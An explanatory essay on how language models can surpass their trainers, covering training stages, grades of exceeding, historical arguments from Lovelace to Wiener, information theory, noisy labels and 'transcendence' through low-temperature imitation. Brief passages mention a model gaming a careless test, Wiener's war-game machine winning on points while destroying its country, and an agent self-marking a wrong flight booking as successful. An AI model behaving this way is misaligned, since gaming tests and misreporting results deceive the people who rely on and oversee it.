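# Can a machine become smarter than its trainers? How automated supervision can take a model past its teachers

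## What it means for a machine to exceed its trainers

A language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly takes actions on a computer, using patterns learned from data rather than rules written by hand. People supply text for it to learn from, show it good answers, grade its attempts and set its tests, and a training procedure adjusts the model accordingly. Any person or program that does this work is a trainer, and the trainer's signal about which outputs are better is supervision. Supervision is automated when the trainer is a program, including another model.

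By late 2026, machines had proved theorems that their trainers could not, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Such results contradict the natural assumption that a machine can never become smarter than its trainers because everything in it came from them. The open questions are how machines surpass their trainers, in which fields, and by how much.

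### How developers train a language model

Training runs in stages, and each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a well-documented example, a family of six open models.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the actual next token more probable. The model acquires most of its knowledge by repeating this process across web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Some of these were synthetic, as the team's own pipelines generated roughly ten trillion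 tokens for pretraining.

The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes such a model as full of knowledge but nearly useless at following commands. When asked a question, it may well continue with more questions, because some web pages do that.

Supervised fine-tuning deals with this. Developers collect a much smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the output they want, and train the model to produce those outputs. The desired output is often called a label. It might be "tumour" or "no tumour" for a medical scan, or a complete example answer for a chatbot. *Controllable AI* (2026) argues that this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has. When another model supplies the labels, the process is called distillation, with that model as the teacher and the model being trained as the student.

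In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model learns from its own attempts. It produces an output, the output receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In symbols, training adjusts the weights to maximise E[R(x)], the average reward R over outputs x that the model generates. The reward can come from human preferences, usually through a reward model, which is a second model that predicts what human judges would prefer. It can also come from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer is right, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for proofs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn in this stage to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

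*What Broke & Why* points out that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes. The procedure can work with one success in fifty tries, but it has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. This is one reason developers pretrain first.

The order of the later stages can vary. For the largest K2 model, the team ran reinforcement learning separately in five areas (search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining questions the model cannot answer). They merged the five resulting models into one, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

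### Three jobs of a trainer

The stages involve three kinds of work for a trainer: demonstrating, judging, and setting the test. Each demands something different of the trainer, so each limits the machine differently, and automating it removes that limit.

Demonstrating means producing the thing the model should copy. People who write web pages do this without knowing it, and paid experts do it on purpose. A demonstrator has to be able to do the task, and the method is limited by how many good examples exist and how good they are. A model that writes demonstrations in bulk removes the first limit, as the ten trillion synthetic tokens suggest, but not the second. Recordings of a teacher at work are "at best as good as the teacher", according to *K2-Horizon*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, likewise concludes for the field as a whole that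 distillation cannot directly push the best models further, because it needs a teacher that already exists. Both statements are about plain copying, and *K2-Horizon* also describes several ways of getting more out of a teacher than the teacher could deliver alone.

Judging work takes less skill than producing it, so someone who could never write a good sonnet may still pick the better of two. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) treats this as the main difference between training a model to copy people and training it on their ratings, because with ratings the target becomes what people approve of instead of what they would have produced. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so the judge's time limits training. A reward model, which learns to predict the judge's ratings, removes that limit, but it also learns the judge's blind spots. *Welcome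 to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that these blind spots usually impose an "impenetrable ceiling" on the model, since it gets no reward for a strategy that its judges undervalue. The paper does not measure this ceiling, and it leaves open how far above the judge's own performance the ceiling sits.

A trainer may also set only the test or the rules. Someone who writes down the rules of chess defines winning, but need not recognise a good move, let alone play one. Once the test exists, a program or the world itself can apply it. Silver and Sutton compare an expert who grades a cake recipe by reading it with a person who eats the cake and reports whether it tasted good. The expert is judging in advance, while the eater is supplying a result. They would have agents learn from results, such as exam marks for a language tutor or the measured strength of a new material.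 This job leaves the most room for the machine to exceed the trainer, because nobody has to be able to tell a good answer by looking at it. The remaining limit is the test. Much of what people want from a machine is hard to write down as a test, and a machine trained against a careless one may learn to pass it without doing what people wanted.

Real models get all three kinds of supervision at once. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) lists public web text, data from other models, and crowd workers who choose between answers. The text and data serve as demonstrations, and the workers act as judges. The company also has a written constitution that sets out the values the finished model's behaviour should match. This is closer to rule-setting, but unlike a rule of chess, a rule about good character can't be applied mechanically, so someone or something still has to judge whether an answer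 complies.

Machines can also do all three jobs at once: setting tasks, demonstrating how to do them and judging the results. To teach its models to use websites, the K2 Team had a language model read a site's homepage and write tasks that the site could support. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, then attempted the tasks on the live site, and the team kept the attempts that Kimi's own evaluation marked as successful. This produced 45,000 recordings for later training. People still chose the process, including the mix of easy and hard, clear and vague tasks, but they didn't have to approve each recording. If Kimi booked the wrong flight but marked the attempt as successful, the mistake went into the training data as a good example.

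The team was more cautious with questions about sets of long documents. Its code required the judging model to come from a different family than the model that answered, which makes sense if models from the same family miss the same errors. On runs with a tight deadline, the team settled for agreement between the model that wrote the question and the one that answered it.

### Four grades of exceeding

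Cunningham separates four grades of "better than its trainers", some far easier to reach than others. For a set of questions with known correct answers, a is the correct answer, hᵢ is the answer of trainer i, and error is the squared distance from a. E stands for the average over all the questions. The machine reaches a grade when its average error is no larger than the amount in the second column. The last column restates this condition for a test on which answers are either right or wrong.

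| Grade | Error to match | What the machine has to match | Score in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | average over i of E[(a − hᵢ)²] | the average trainer | 75 |
| Medium | E[(a − average of the hᵢ)²] | the trainers' averaged answer | 75 |
| Strong | smallest, over i, of E[(a − hᵢ)²] | the best single trainer | 80 |
| Super-strong | E[smallest, over i, of (a − hᵢ)²] | the best trainer on each question | 95 |

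The last two rows differ only in where "smallest" appears. For the strong grade, you pick one trainer for the whole test, while for the super-strong grade you pick again at each question, with perfect hindsight about whom to ask.

Suppose trainer A gets 80 of 100 questions right, trainer B gets 70, and at least one of them is right on 95. Then both are right on 55, only A on 25, only B on 15, and neither on 5. Their average score is 75.

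A machine that scores 78 beats the average trainer but not A, while one that scores 85 beats both trainers. It could reach 85 without any new knowledge, by following A everywhere except on five of the questions that only B can answer. To do this, it needs some sense of which trainer to believe on each question. Perfect judgement about that would give it a score of at most 95, so a machine that scores 97 must have correctly answered at least two questions that neither trainer could.

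If the test is multiple choice with four options, blind guessing on the five hard questions gets two or more of them right over a third of the time, so the small margin in that 97 proves little on its own. A machine with a low total may still have new knowledge, since it could score 60 and get all five hard questions right. Someone has to check the answers one at a time to find out.

With only two trainers, the medium grade is nearly redundant in this example. Right-or-wrong answers can't be averaged, so the natural substitute is a vote, but on the 40 questions where exactly one trainer is right, a vote between two people is a coin toss. The expected score is therefore 75 again. Averaging can help more with numerical answers. If a tower is 100 metres tall and the trainers guess 90 and 120, the average is 105, which is closer than either guess. But if they guess 100 and 160, the average is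 130, which is worse than the first trainer's guess. This is why, as Cunningham notes, the medium and strong grades have no fixed order, since either the crowd or the expert can be harder to beat.

The difficulty of a grade also depends on the number of trainers. With a single teacher, all four grades are the same, because the average trainer is also the best one. With the whole internet as trainer, the super-strong grade means doing as well on every question as the contributor who knew most about it. Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily reach the first three grades and regards the fourth as the interesting one. He proposes five mechanisms by which an imitator might outdo people, though only some of them could help it reach the fourth.

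To say that a machine exceeds its trainers to any degree, we have to assume a correct answer that does not simply come from them. Some questions have no such answer. A sentence means more or less what competent readers take it to mean, so a machine can be more consistent than an individual reader but can hardly be right where all readers are wrong. Other questions do have a correct answer, but the test does not use it. For example, if people labelled the photographs in a test, a machine that spots a dog they all missed is marked wrong.

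### One task or many, better or faster

Whether a machine exceeds its trainers can depend on which questions are used to compare them. Cunningham dates the point when machines surpassed people at arithmetic to 1642, the year of Pascal's calculator. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played far better than any of its programmers, to show that builders can be weaker than what they build. Neither machine could do anything else. Language models are much broader, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged" because they succeed on very hard tests and fail some simple ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported top scores for its newest model on a very wide range of tests, but judged in the same document that the model was not close to replacing the company's own researchers and engineers, especially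 the senior ones.

A good test can settle whether a machine exceeds its trainers on a particular task. Showing that it exceeds them in general takes more evidence, because that claim covers nearly everything they can do, including work for which nobody has a good test.

A machine can also be faster or cheaper than its trainers without being smarter. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* suggests that a machine could learn human skills and then carry them out "faster and with a lower error rate". Only the lower error rate counts as exceeding humans in Cunningham's sense. The K2 Team's models come with a useful add-on that makes them write up to 2.2 times faster, but it doesn't change the quality of their output, so it makes them no smarter.

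Speed can lead to better answers, however, if there is a way to tell which answers are good. If the model described earlier, which solves a problem once in fifty tries, makes 200 independent attempts, there is about a 98% chance that at least one is correct. The problem counts as solved if a verifier can pick out a correct answer, but without a verifier, a person has to search the 200 attempts for one.

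## The argument that a machine cannot exceed its trainers

The belief that a machine cannot outdo its makers is much older than machine learning. Several arguments support it, and each has a different flaw. The argument about judges is partly right and still affects how developers train models.

### Lovelace and Turing on originality

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To prevent exaggerated hopes, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Later writers turned the passage into an argument that a machine can produce nothing people do not already know, because it only carries out orders and people cannot order what they do not know.

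Lovelace did not believe the middle step. In the same notes she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out, provided someone knew which operations to perform. She gave the Moon's orbit as an example. Astronomers had calculated about 295 of the numbers that describe its irregularities, but their results agreed exactly on only 101, and they disagreed even on the sign of 14. Lovelace put most such errors down to faulty calculation, which the engine would avoid. So she expected the machine to beat experts at a task they already knew how to do, but she denied that it could anticipate mathematical truths.

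Turing (1950) thought the objection came from a false assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind which has a fact also has all of the fact's consequences. If that were so, there would be "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences", and a machine that worked them out would add nothing. But people see only a few of the consequences of what they know. Turing admitted that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated too hastily what they would do.

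He also proposed a machine that would learn. People would program something like a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine, and would choose lessons without knowing what it would learn from them. It is therefore odd to insist that such a machine does only what people know how to order it to do. Turing had little evidence for this in 1950. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

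One could still credit the teachers with whatever the machine produces. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. A standard of originality that excludes every trained machine would also exclude most educated people.

### Whether a designer limits the product

In February 1950 an article in Scientific American, *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, suggested that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". Two years later the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby published *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He was arguing against the view that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer can.

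Ashby thought the question extended beyond chess, according to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that collects several of his papers. A famous argument for the existence of God rests on the premise that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. Ashby answered that a machine can if its designer lets it use information from its own experience, because the environment then supplies the additional design.

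Ashby explained the mechanism in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He argued that producing ideas is easy and picking the right one is hard. A child who doodles symbols for long enough will write cos²x + sin²x = 1, but will just as readily write that the sum is 2. With some mathematical training, the child stops writing the wrong versions. On this view, intelligence is mostly selection, and a person can select in two stages, as a gardener does by choosing a sieve that then separates the stones from the soil.

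Ashby quantified this with the example of a telephone call. He knows two plumbers and decides to ring Green instead of Brown, a choice between two options, or one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, so his one-bit choice has directed a selection of 15.6 bits (2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000).

The example somewhat overstates the case, since somebody had to compile the directory. But Ashby did not think that selection came from nowhere. He compared the designer to a stoker who drives a whole factory by shovelling coal. The stoker does not violate conservation of energy, because most of the energy was in the coal. For a learning machine, the coal corresponds to all the things it can try, together with the results of trying them. Turing had a similar plan. In a 1946 letter to Ashby that Greif (2018) quotes, he hoped to make his machine "try out variations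 of behaviour and accept or reject them".

Ashby had already built a device that did this, the Homeostat. It consisted of four electrical boxes that disturbed one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle in the middle, the machine changed its own settings, using a table of about 300,000 random combinations, until they did. Ashby had supplied the table and the condition for stopping without working out which combinations would succeed.

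How far a machine can outdo its designer through such a search depends a good deal on whether it can detect partial success. If a problem has a thousand parts and each can take a hundred values, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for any computer to try. But if the machine can check each part before it has found the others, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one a second. Most real problems fall somewhere between these extremes.

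Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had a better example than the Homeostat. An IBM program for checkers (draughts) scored possible moves by adding up factors that people had chosen, such as pieces gained and mobility, each with its own weight. Between games the program reviewed its record and changed the weights to those that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it, although it was still clumsy in the endgame, where it kept using the strategy that had worked earlier. Wiener concluded that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He thought this made them dangerous as well as effective, since they might act faster than people could understand them.

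Arthur Samuel, the man it beat, published a rebuttal of Wiener's 1960 article four months later. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argues that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel seems to have objected mainly to Wiener's alarm. He called another of Wiener's papers, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

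The two men could both be right. Samuel put in a rule for adjusting weights, and the program beat him using weights that followed from that rule and the games. His slogan is false if only what he knew counts as "put in". It is true if everything that follows from the rule counts, but then it doesn't imply that the programmer can play as well as the program.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter take a view closer to Samuel's in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They write that today's models are "doing exactly what we built them to do, extremely fast". They point out that a model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so making it smarter takes another training run, for which they say people must curate new data. This is an argument against machines improving themselves unaided, but it leaves open how good the next training run can make them. Riemer and Peter themselves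 accept that AI "vastly exceeds us at some tasks", though they dispute the idea of a single scale on which machines overtake people in general.

### What information theory limits

A more mathematical version of the claim relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose a truth T can reach a model M only through training data D. Then

I(T; M) ≤ I(T; D)

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Training is a way of processing data, and no processing can add information about T that the data lacked. If the data came from people, the argument goes, then the model cannot know more than people put into it.

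The theorem does rule some things out. Suppose someone hides a coin in one of eight boxes, chosen at random, and the only clue is a note that narrows the choice to four. Finding the coin takes three bits of information, and the note provides one. A model of any size that learns from the note will pick the right box at most one time in four. Similarly, training on old letters cannot recover the contents of a lost letter, except where the surviving letters contain evidence of them.

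The bound is looser than it looks, though, because D is all the data together. Millions of people wrote the text that a language model learns from, and none of them has read more than a small fraction of it. A model could therefore hold more information than any one of its trainers without coming near the limit.

The inequality also limits information but does not limit accuracy. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is never right, yet it carries complete information about the temperature, because anyone who learns of the fault can subtract three to get the correct temperature. Similarly, a student could outscore a teacher who makes a consistent mistake if the student has some way to discover the mistake.

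Chess reveals a larger gap. The rules determine the best move in any position (or several equally good ones), so in the information-theoretic sense, anyone who knows the rules has no uncertainty about it. By that measure, a beginner with a rulebook is as well informed as the world champion. The beginner lacks the results of a great deal of calculation, which the inequality does not count. Similarly, in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis followed from the axioms before it was proved in 2026, and mathematicians did not need more data to prove it.

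*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that does count calculation. One of its puzzles is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself superhuman chess from the rules alone. Because the rules and the training procedure are both short, standard information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it ended up with megabytes of learned weights. The paper attributes this mismatch to the theory's assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power.

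Their alternative starts with a learner that has a fixed time limit. Among all the programs P that run within the limit, they look for the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of additional bits needed to specify the data X given the program's predictions. For the best program, |P| is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure this learner can extract from it, and the other term measures what looks random to the learner. A file of repeated ones and zeros scores low on both, while a file of coin tosses has high randomness and almost no epiplexity.

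To show that computation can create structure, the team trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells, each on or off, after 48 rounds of a simple rule. In each round, a cell's next state depended only on itself and its two neighbours. With rule 15 (the numbers come from a standard list), the models learned the pattern almost at once and had little left to learn. With rule 30, the outcome looked like noise and the models made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as training went on. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much for the models to learn.

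The order of the data also mattered. The team trained models on a large collection of chess games, with the final board placed either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final board is harder, and the models that had to do it extracted more structure. With further training, they also judged more accurately who was ahead in a position, although they were no better at chess puzzles. Both groups of models had seen the same games, so in the ordinary sense they had received the same information.

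This is a good answer to the idea that a fixed amount of data puts a fixed limit on what a model can learn. It is weaker evidence that any particular model will surpass its trainers. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner picks up, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be useless for a given task. A model could also learn a lot of structure from data that is wrong.

### Predicting people and matching them

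A separate argument concerns pretraining. A model's predictions score best, on average, when its probabilities match those of the process that produced the text. People wrote that text, so the best possible model writes just as people do, and no better.

Silver and Sutton accept a version of this argument. They say that human data alone will not enable a model to produce new theorems and inventions, because these go beyond what people have written down so far. They do not think this limit applies to a model that learns from experience, by acting and seeing what happens.

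*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* argues that even a model trained only to predict what people wrote could come to understand things they didn't. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night, but he never discovered the laws that govern the planets. Suppose a model that has never heard of Brahe, and has read nothing written after 1601, has to predict each number in his journal. Brahe only had to write down what he saw, but the model has to work out beforehand where Mars will be, including on the nights when it seems to move backwards. Training strengthens whatever inside the model gets this right, so a good enough predictor would end up with some grasp of planetary motion that Brahe never had.

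The same gap between recording and predicting exists in more ordinary text. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses a hospital report that breaks off just before giving a patient's ammonia level. The doctor could read the level off a test result, while the model has to infer it from the symptoms. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about the page of a murder mystery that names the killer. The novelist may have chosen the killer before starting to write, but a model has to work out who it is from the earlier pages to predict the name.

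Finzi and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They had a program generate sequences of eight symbols from a random table giving the chance that each symbol would follow each other symbol. The models saw the table with some entries missing and had to predict the sequence. They learned to estimate the missing entries from the symbols they had seen so far, and reached about the lowest error possible in theory. The generating program had the whole table and never had to estimate anything, so the models learned a skill that was not part of the process that made their data.

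So being trained to predict people does not, in principle, limit a model to their level. In practice, whether it can surpass them depends on how hard the hidden cause is to recover. When models had to predict the outcome of rule 30 with some of the starting cells hidden, the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. A model may also find a shortcut that predicts well enough without the real explanation. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* acknowledges in a note that language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics, which is a problem for its argument about Mars.

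A model can also write worse answers than it is capable of. If a mediocre doctor's report breaks off before the diagnosis, a perfect predictor will continue it with a mediocre doctor's diagnosis, even if it could have made a better one. A model that only imitates a group provably gets only the group's average score. To get the better diagnosis, someone has to change the model's objective, for instance by rewarding it for being right.

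### The judge's ceiling

The argument also applies to reinforcement learning when a teacher decides the rewards. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that "will satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)". If the criterion is the teacher's opinion, a teacher who cannot recognise an improvement will not give it a higher score, so training does not push the machine towards it.

Let Q(x) be the real quality of an output x and J(x) the judge's score. Training raises the average of J. Suppose x is better than y, so that Q(x) > Q(y). If J(x) = J(y), training gives x no advantage. If J(y) > J(x), training moves the machine towards the worse output, and more training moves it further.

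Suppose a chess teacher of modest ability marks a student's moves one at a time. A quiet move that wins the game twenty moves later looks ordinary to the teacher and gets an ordinary mark, while a flashy sacrifice that loses may get a high one. A student who cares only about marks will learn to make flashy sacrifices.

This argument is sound, but it limits the machine only to what its judge can recognise, which may be well above what the judge can do. Turing pointed out that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of them. Yet twenty yes-or-no verdicts can single out one strategy from a million, even one the teacher could not have thought of, if each verdict halves the number of strategies left.

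The judge also does not have to be reliable. If a judge who compares two answers picks the better one only 55% of the time, a single verdict is barely better than a coin flip. But over 1,000 comparisons the better answer wins about 550, and training follows the average. Systematic error is more harmful. If the judge picks the better answer only 45% of the time, additional verdicts make it more likely that training will mislead the machine.

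The machine may also surpass the judge by using an ability it picked up in pretraining, or one it learned on problems the judge can assess and then applied to harder ones. The argument shows only that the judge's rewards do not favour an improvement on problems where the judge cannot detect it. How much skill carries over to harder problems has to be determined by experiment.

Finally, the trainer can change what the judge looks at. The modest chess teacher cannot see why the quiet move is good but can recognise checkmate. If the student's marks depend on who wins, the quiet move earns higher marks, and the teacher's understanding of chess no longer limits the student. This is why Silver and Sutton want machines to learn from results. It works as long as the result is what people care about, as it is in chess. Wiener worried about a machine that learned to fight a war by playing war games.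 If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, he wrote, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

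## Learning from many imperfect trainers

A model can surpass its trainers by imitating them, without rewards or tests, if it has many trainers and they differ. Their mistakes can cancel out if they make different ones, and the model can learn each subject from the trainers who understand it. Sometimes it can also combine facts from two trainers to answer a question that neither of them could.

### Averaging out mistakes

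Suppose three people answer a true-or-false question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³, or 34.3% of the time) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%), so it is right 78% of the time. A majority of eleven such people is right 92% of the time, even though each person is still right only 70% of the time.

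This fails if everyone makes the same errors. Eleven people who all repeat the mistakes of one faulty textbook will give the same answers, so their vote will stay at 70%. In most real groups, errors are partly shared. Suppose everyone gives the same wrong answer to 20 questions out of 100, and on the other 80 each person is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the rest. Each person still scores 70 on average, and a vote still helps, but no number of voters will get the group past 80.

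The table shows the majority's expected score out of 100 in each case. A single voter always scores 70.

| Voters | Independent errors | Identical errors | Misconception shared on 20 questions, independent errors on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 78 | 70 | 77 |
| 11 | 92 | 70 | 80 |
| 101 | over 99.9 | 70 | 80 |

Averaging trainers' judgments reduces random errors, which vary from one person or occasion to the next, but not systematic errors, which trainers share or repeat.

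### Learning from wrong labels

A neural network can tolerate a surprising amount of random error in its training labels. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Who Said What* using MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They replaced some of the correct labels with random wrong digits, then trained a small network on the result. They changed the labels only once, before training, so a mislabeled image stayed mislabeled throughout.

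With clean labels, the network misclassified 1.01% of the test images. When each training label had a 50% chance of being wrong, it misclassified 2.29%. When the chance was 80%, it misclassified 8.23%, so it was right on more than 90% of the test images even though only about 20% of its training labels were correct.

When 80% of the labels are wrong, about 20 of every 100 images of a 3 are still labeled 3. The other 80 labels are spread over the nine wrong digits, about 9 each. Nothing in an image indicates which wrong label it will get, so the network's best prediction is a 20% probability for 3 and about 9% for each other digit. Its top answer is then 3, which is correct. The network doesn't need to know which labels are wrong, because it is in effect averaging over thousands of similar images. If 90% of the labels were wrong, all ten digits would be equally common, and the network could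 not learn which one was correct.

The student pays for the noise in data. A correct label settles a choice among ten digits, which takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information. After a label with 80% noise, the remaining uncertainty is

0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.089) ≈ 3.26 bits

so the label has supplied only about 0.064 bits. It should therefore take roughly 50 noisy labels to replace one clean one. By this reasoning, Guan and colleagues predicted that 60,000 noisy labels would be worth 1,148 clean ones, and in practice the network needed about 1,000 clean labels to do as well. So the student can far outscore its teacher without breaking the data processing inequality.

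Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the study's authors, brought up the result in Sana's *Rethinking AI’s power and limits*, a podcast interview. The interviewer had asked whether language models would need something like self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, to go beyond what people know. Hinton thought it might help but wasn't entirely necessary. He compared the network to a good student who dismisses half of what an advisor tells them as rubbish, listens to the other half, and ends up smarter than the advisor. (He remembered the error as 5% or less, which undersells the experiment.)

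The comparison makes advisors look better than they are, because their mistakes are seldom random. A teacher might label every digit correctly except for calling each 4 a 9. About a tenth of the digits are 4s, so this teacher would be right about 90% of the time. A network trained on these labels would learn the mistake as readily as everything else and get about 10% of the test images wrong. The network in the experiment made fewer errors than that, even though its teacher was right only 20% of the time.

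Human labels contain both kinds of error. Guan and colleagues also worked with eye doctors who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. On a five-point scale, two doctors gave the same grade 55.4% of the time. When one doctor graded the same image twice, the two grades matched 70.7% of the time, so at least part of the error was random.

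A network trained the usual way, on the doctors' average opinion, disagreed with the consensus of three retina specialists on 23.83% of the test images. Guan and colleagues instead used the information about which doctor gave each grade. They trained a network to predict the grade each doctor would give and averaged the predictions, which cut the error to 21.86%. Giving some doctors more weight than others cut it further, to 20.58%. The researchers set the weights by checking how well the predictions for some doctors matched the grades that others had given. This can detect a doctor who disagrees with the rest, but not a mistake that the rest share.

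### When a perfect imitator beats everyone it imitates

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, applied the idea to models that generate text or moves. Suppose k experts f₁ to fₖ produce the training data, and R(f) is the average reward that an expert or model f earns on some task. A model f̂ that learned only by imitation achieves transcendence if

R(f̂) > largest of R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)

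In words, it has to beat the best single expert in its data, which is the strong grade in Cunningham's terms.

The paper first proves that perfect imitation isn't enough. Assume that every expert is equally likely to respond to any given input. A perfect imitator then gives each response its average probability across the experts. Since the expected reward is just the rewards weighted by these probabilities, it averages in the same way:

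R(f̂) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k

An average cannot be larger than the largest number that went into it, so the perfect imitator never beats the best expert.

The solution is to change how the model uses its probabilities after training. Most language models have a setting for this called temperature. At temperature 1, the model picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option. At a lower temperature τ, the usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the most likely options. When the temperature is close to zero, the model almost always picks the top option.

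Suppose two chess players face a position with one good move, and each finds it 40% of the time. Otherwise, the first player blunders with a knight and the second with a bishop. A perfect imitator of the pair plays the good move 40% of the time and each blunder 30% of the time, so it does as well as they do. At temperature 0.5 it plays the good move 47% of the time, and at temperature 0.1, 90% of the time. The good move is the most popular choice overall because the players make different blunders.

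Low temperature therefore works like a vote. In a companion article, also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) imagine a man who has never played chess playing a decent player in front of a large audience of weak players. The audience shouts suggestions, and he plays whichever move is loudest. As long as most of them don't overlook the same danger at once, he will play better than any of them could.

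The paper proves that imitation at a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when such a vote would. It also describes two situations in which the vote wins. In the first, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes responds at random, much like the digit teacher. In the second, each expert is perfect in one field and guesses at random in all the others. In both cases, the wrong answers are spread across the other options, so the right answer gets the most votes. These are favourable assumptions, since people who don't know an answer rarely guess at random.

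To test the theory, the team trained small networks, called ChessFormer, on human games from the website Lichess. Each network was trained only on games between players below a certain rating. The training data was plain text listing each game's moves and result, without the rules, the positions of the pieces or the players' ratings. The team then calculated each network's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its easier settings. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

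At a temperature near zero, the networks that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, roughly the rating of an average player. (Elsewhere the paper puts the first network at about 1450.) Zhang and Malach say their work began with Maia 1, an earlier program that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest network's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until it makes one blunder, which the vote avoids.

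The third network, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was less varied. They think a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but that random errors don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000 in the same way. As evidence, they found that stronger players chose more similar moves in the same position, though they could check this only in positions that appeared many times. But all three networks ended up at about the same level, which would also fit a simpler explanation, that a network of this size working only from text may not get much past 1500, whoever it learns from.

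Either way, the experiment clearly shows an imitator beating everyone it imitated. The result is modest, though, because the imitated players were weak and the imitator was only average. The team warns that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Learning each subject from those who know it

The proof that a perfect imitator cannot outperform the best expert assumed that all the experts are equally likely to respond to any given input. That assumption doesn't hold for human writing, because lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers most of the text about codes.

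Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer take a test with equal numbers of questions on law and cryptography. Each gets 90% right in their own subject and 30% in the other, so each scores 60% overall. A model is trained on text they wrote, and each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject. Even at temperature 1, where the model gives each expert's answers as often as they appear in the text, it gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78% right in both subjects, 18 points more than either expert's overall score. If the two had written equal amounts on each subject, the model would score 60%. If each had written 80% of the text on the other's subject, it would score 42%.

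Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, as opposed to skill denoising, their term for averaging out errors. They prove that a perfect imitator of two experts, a and b, can beat them both only if

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

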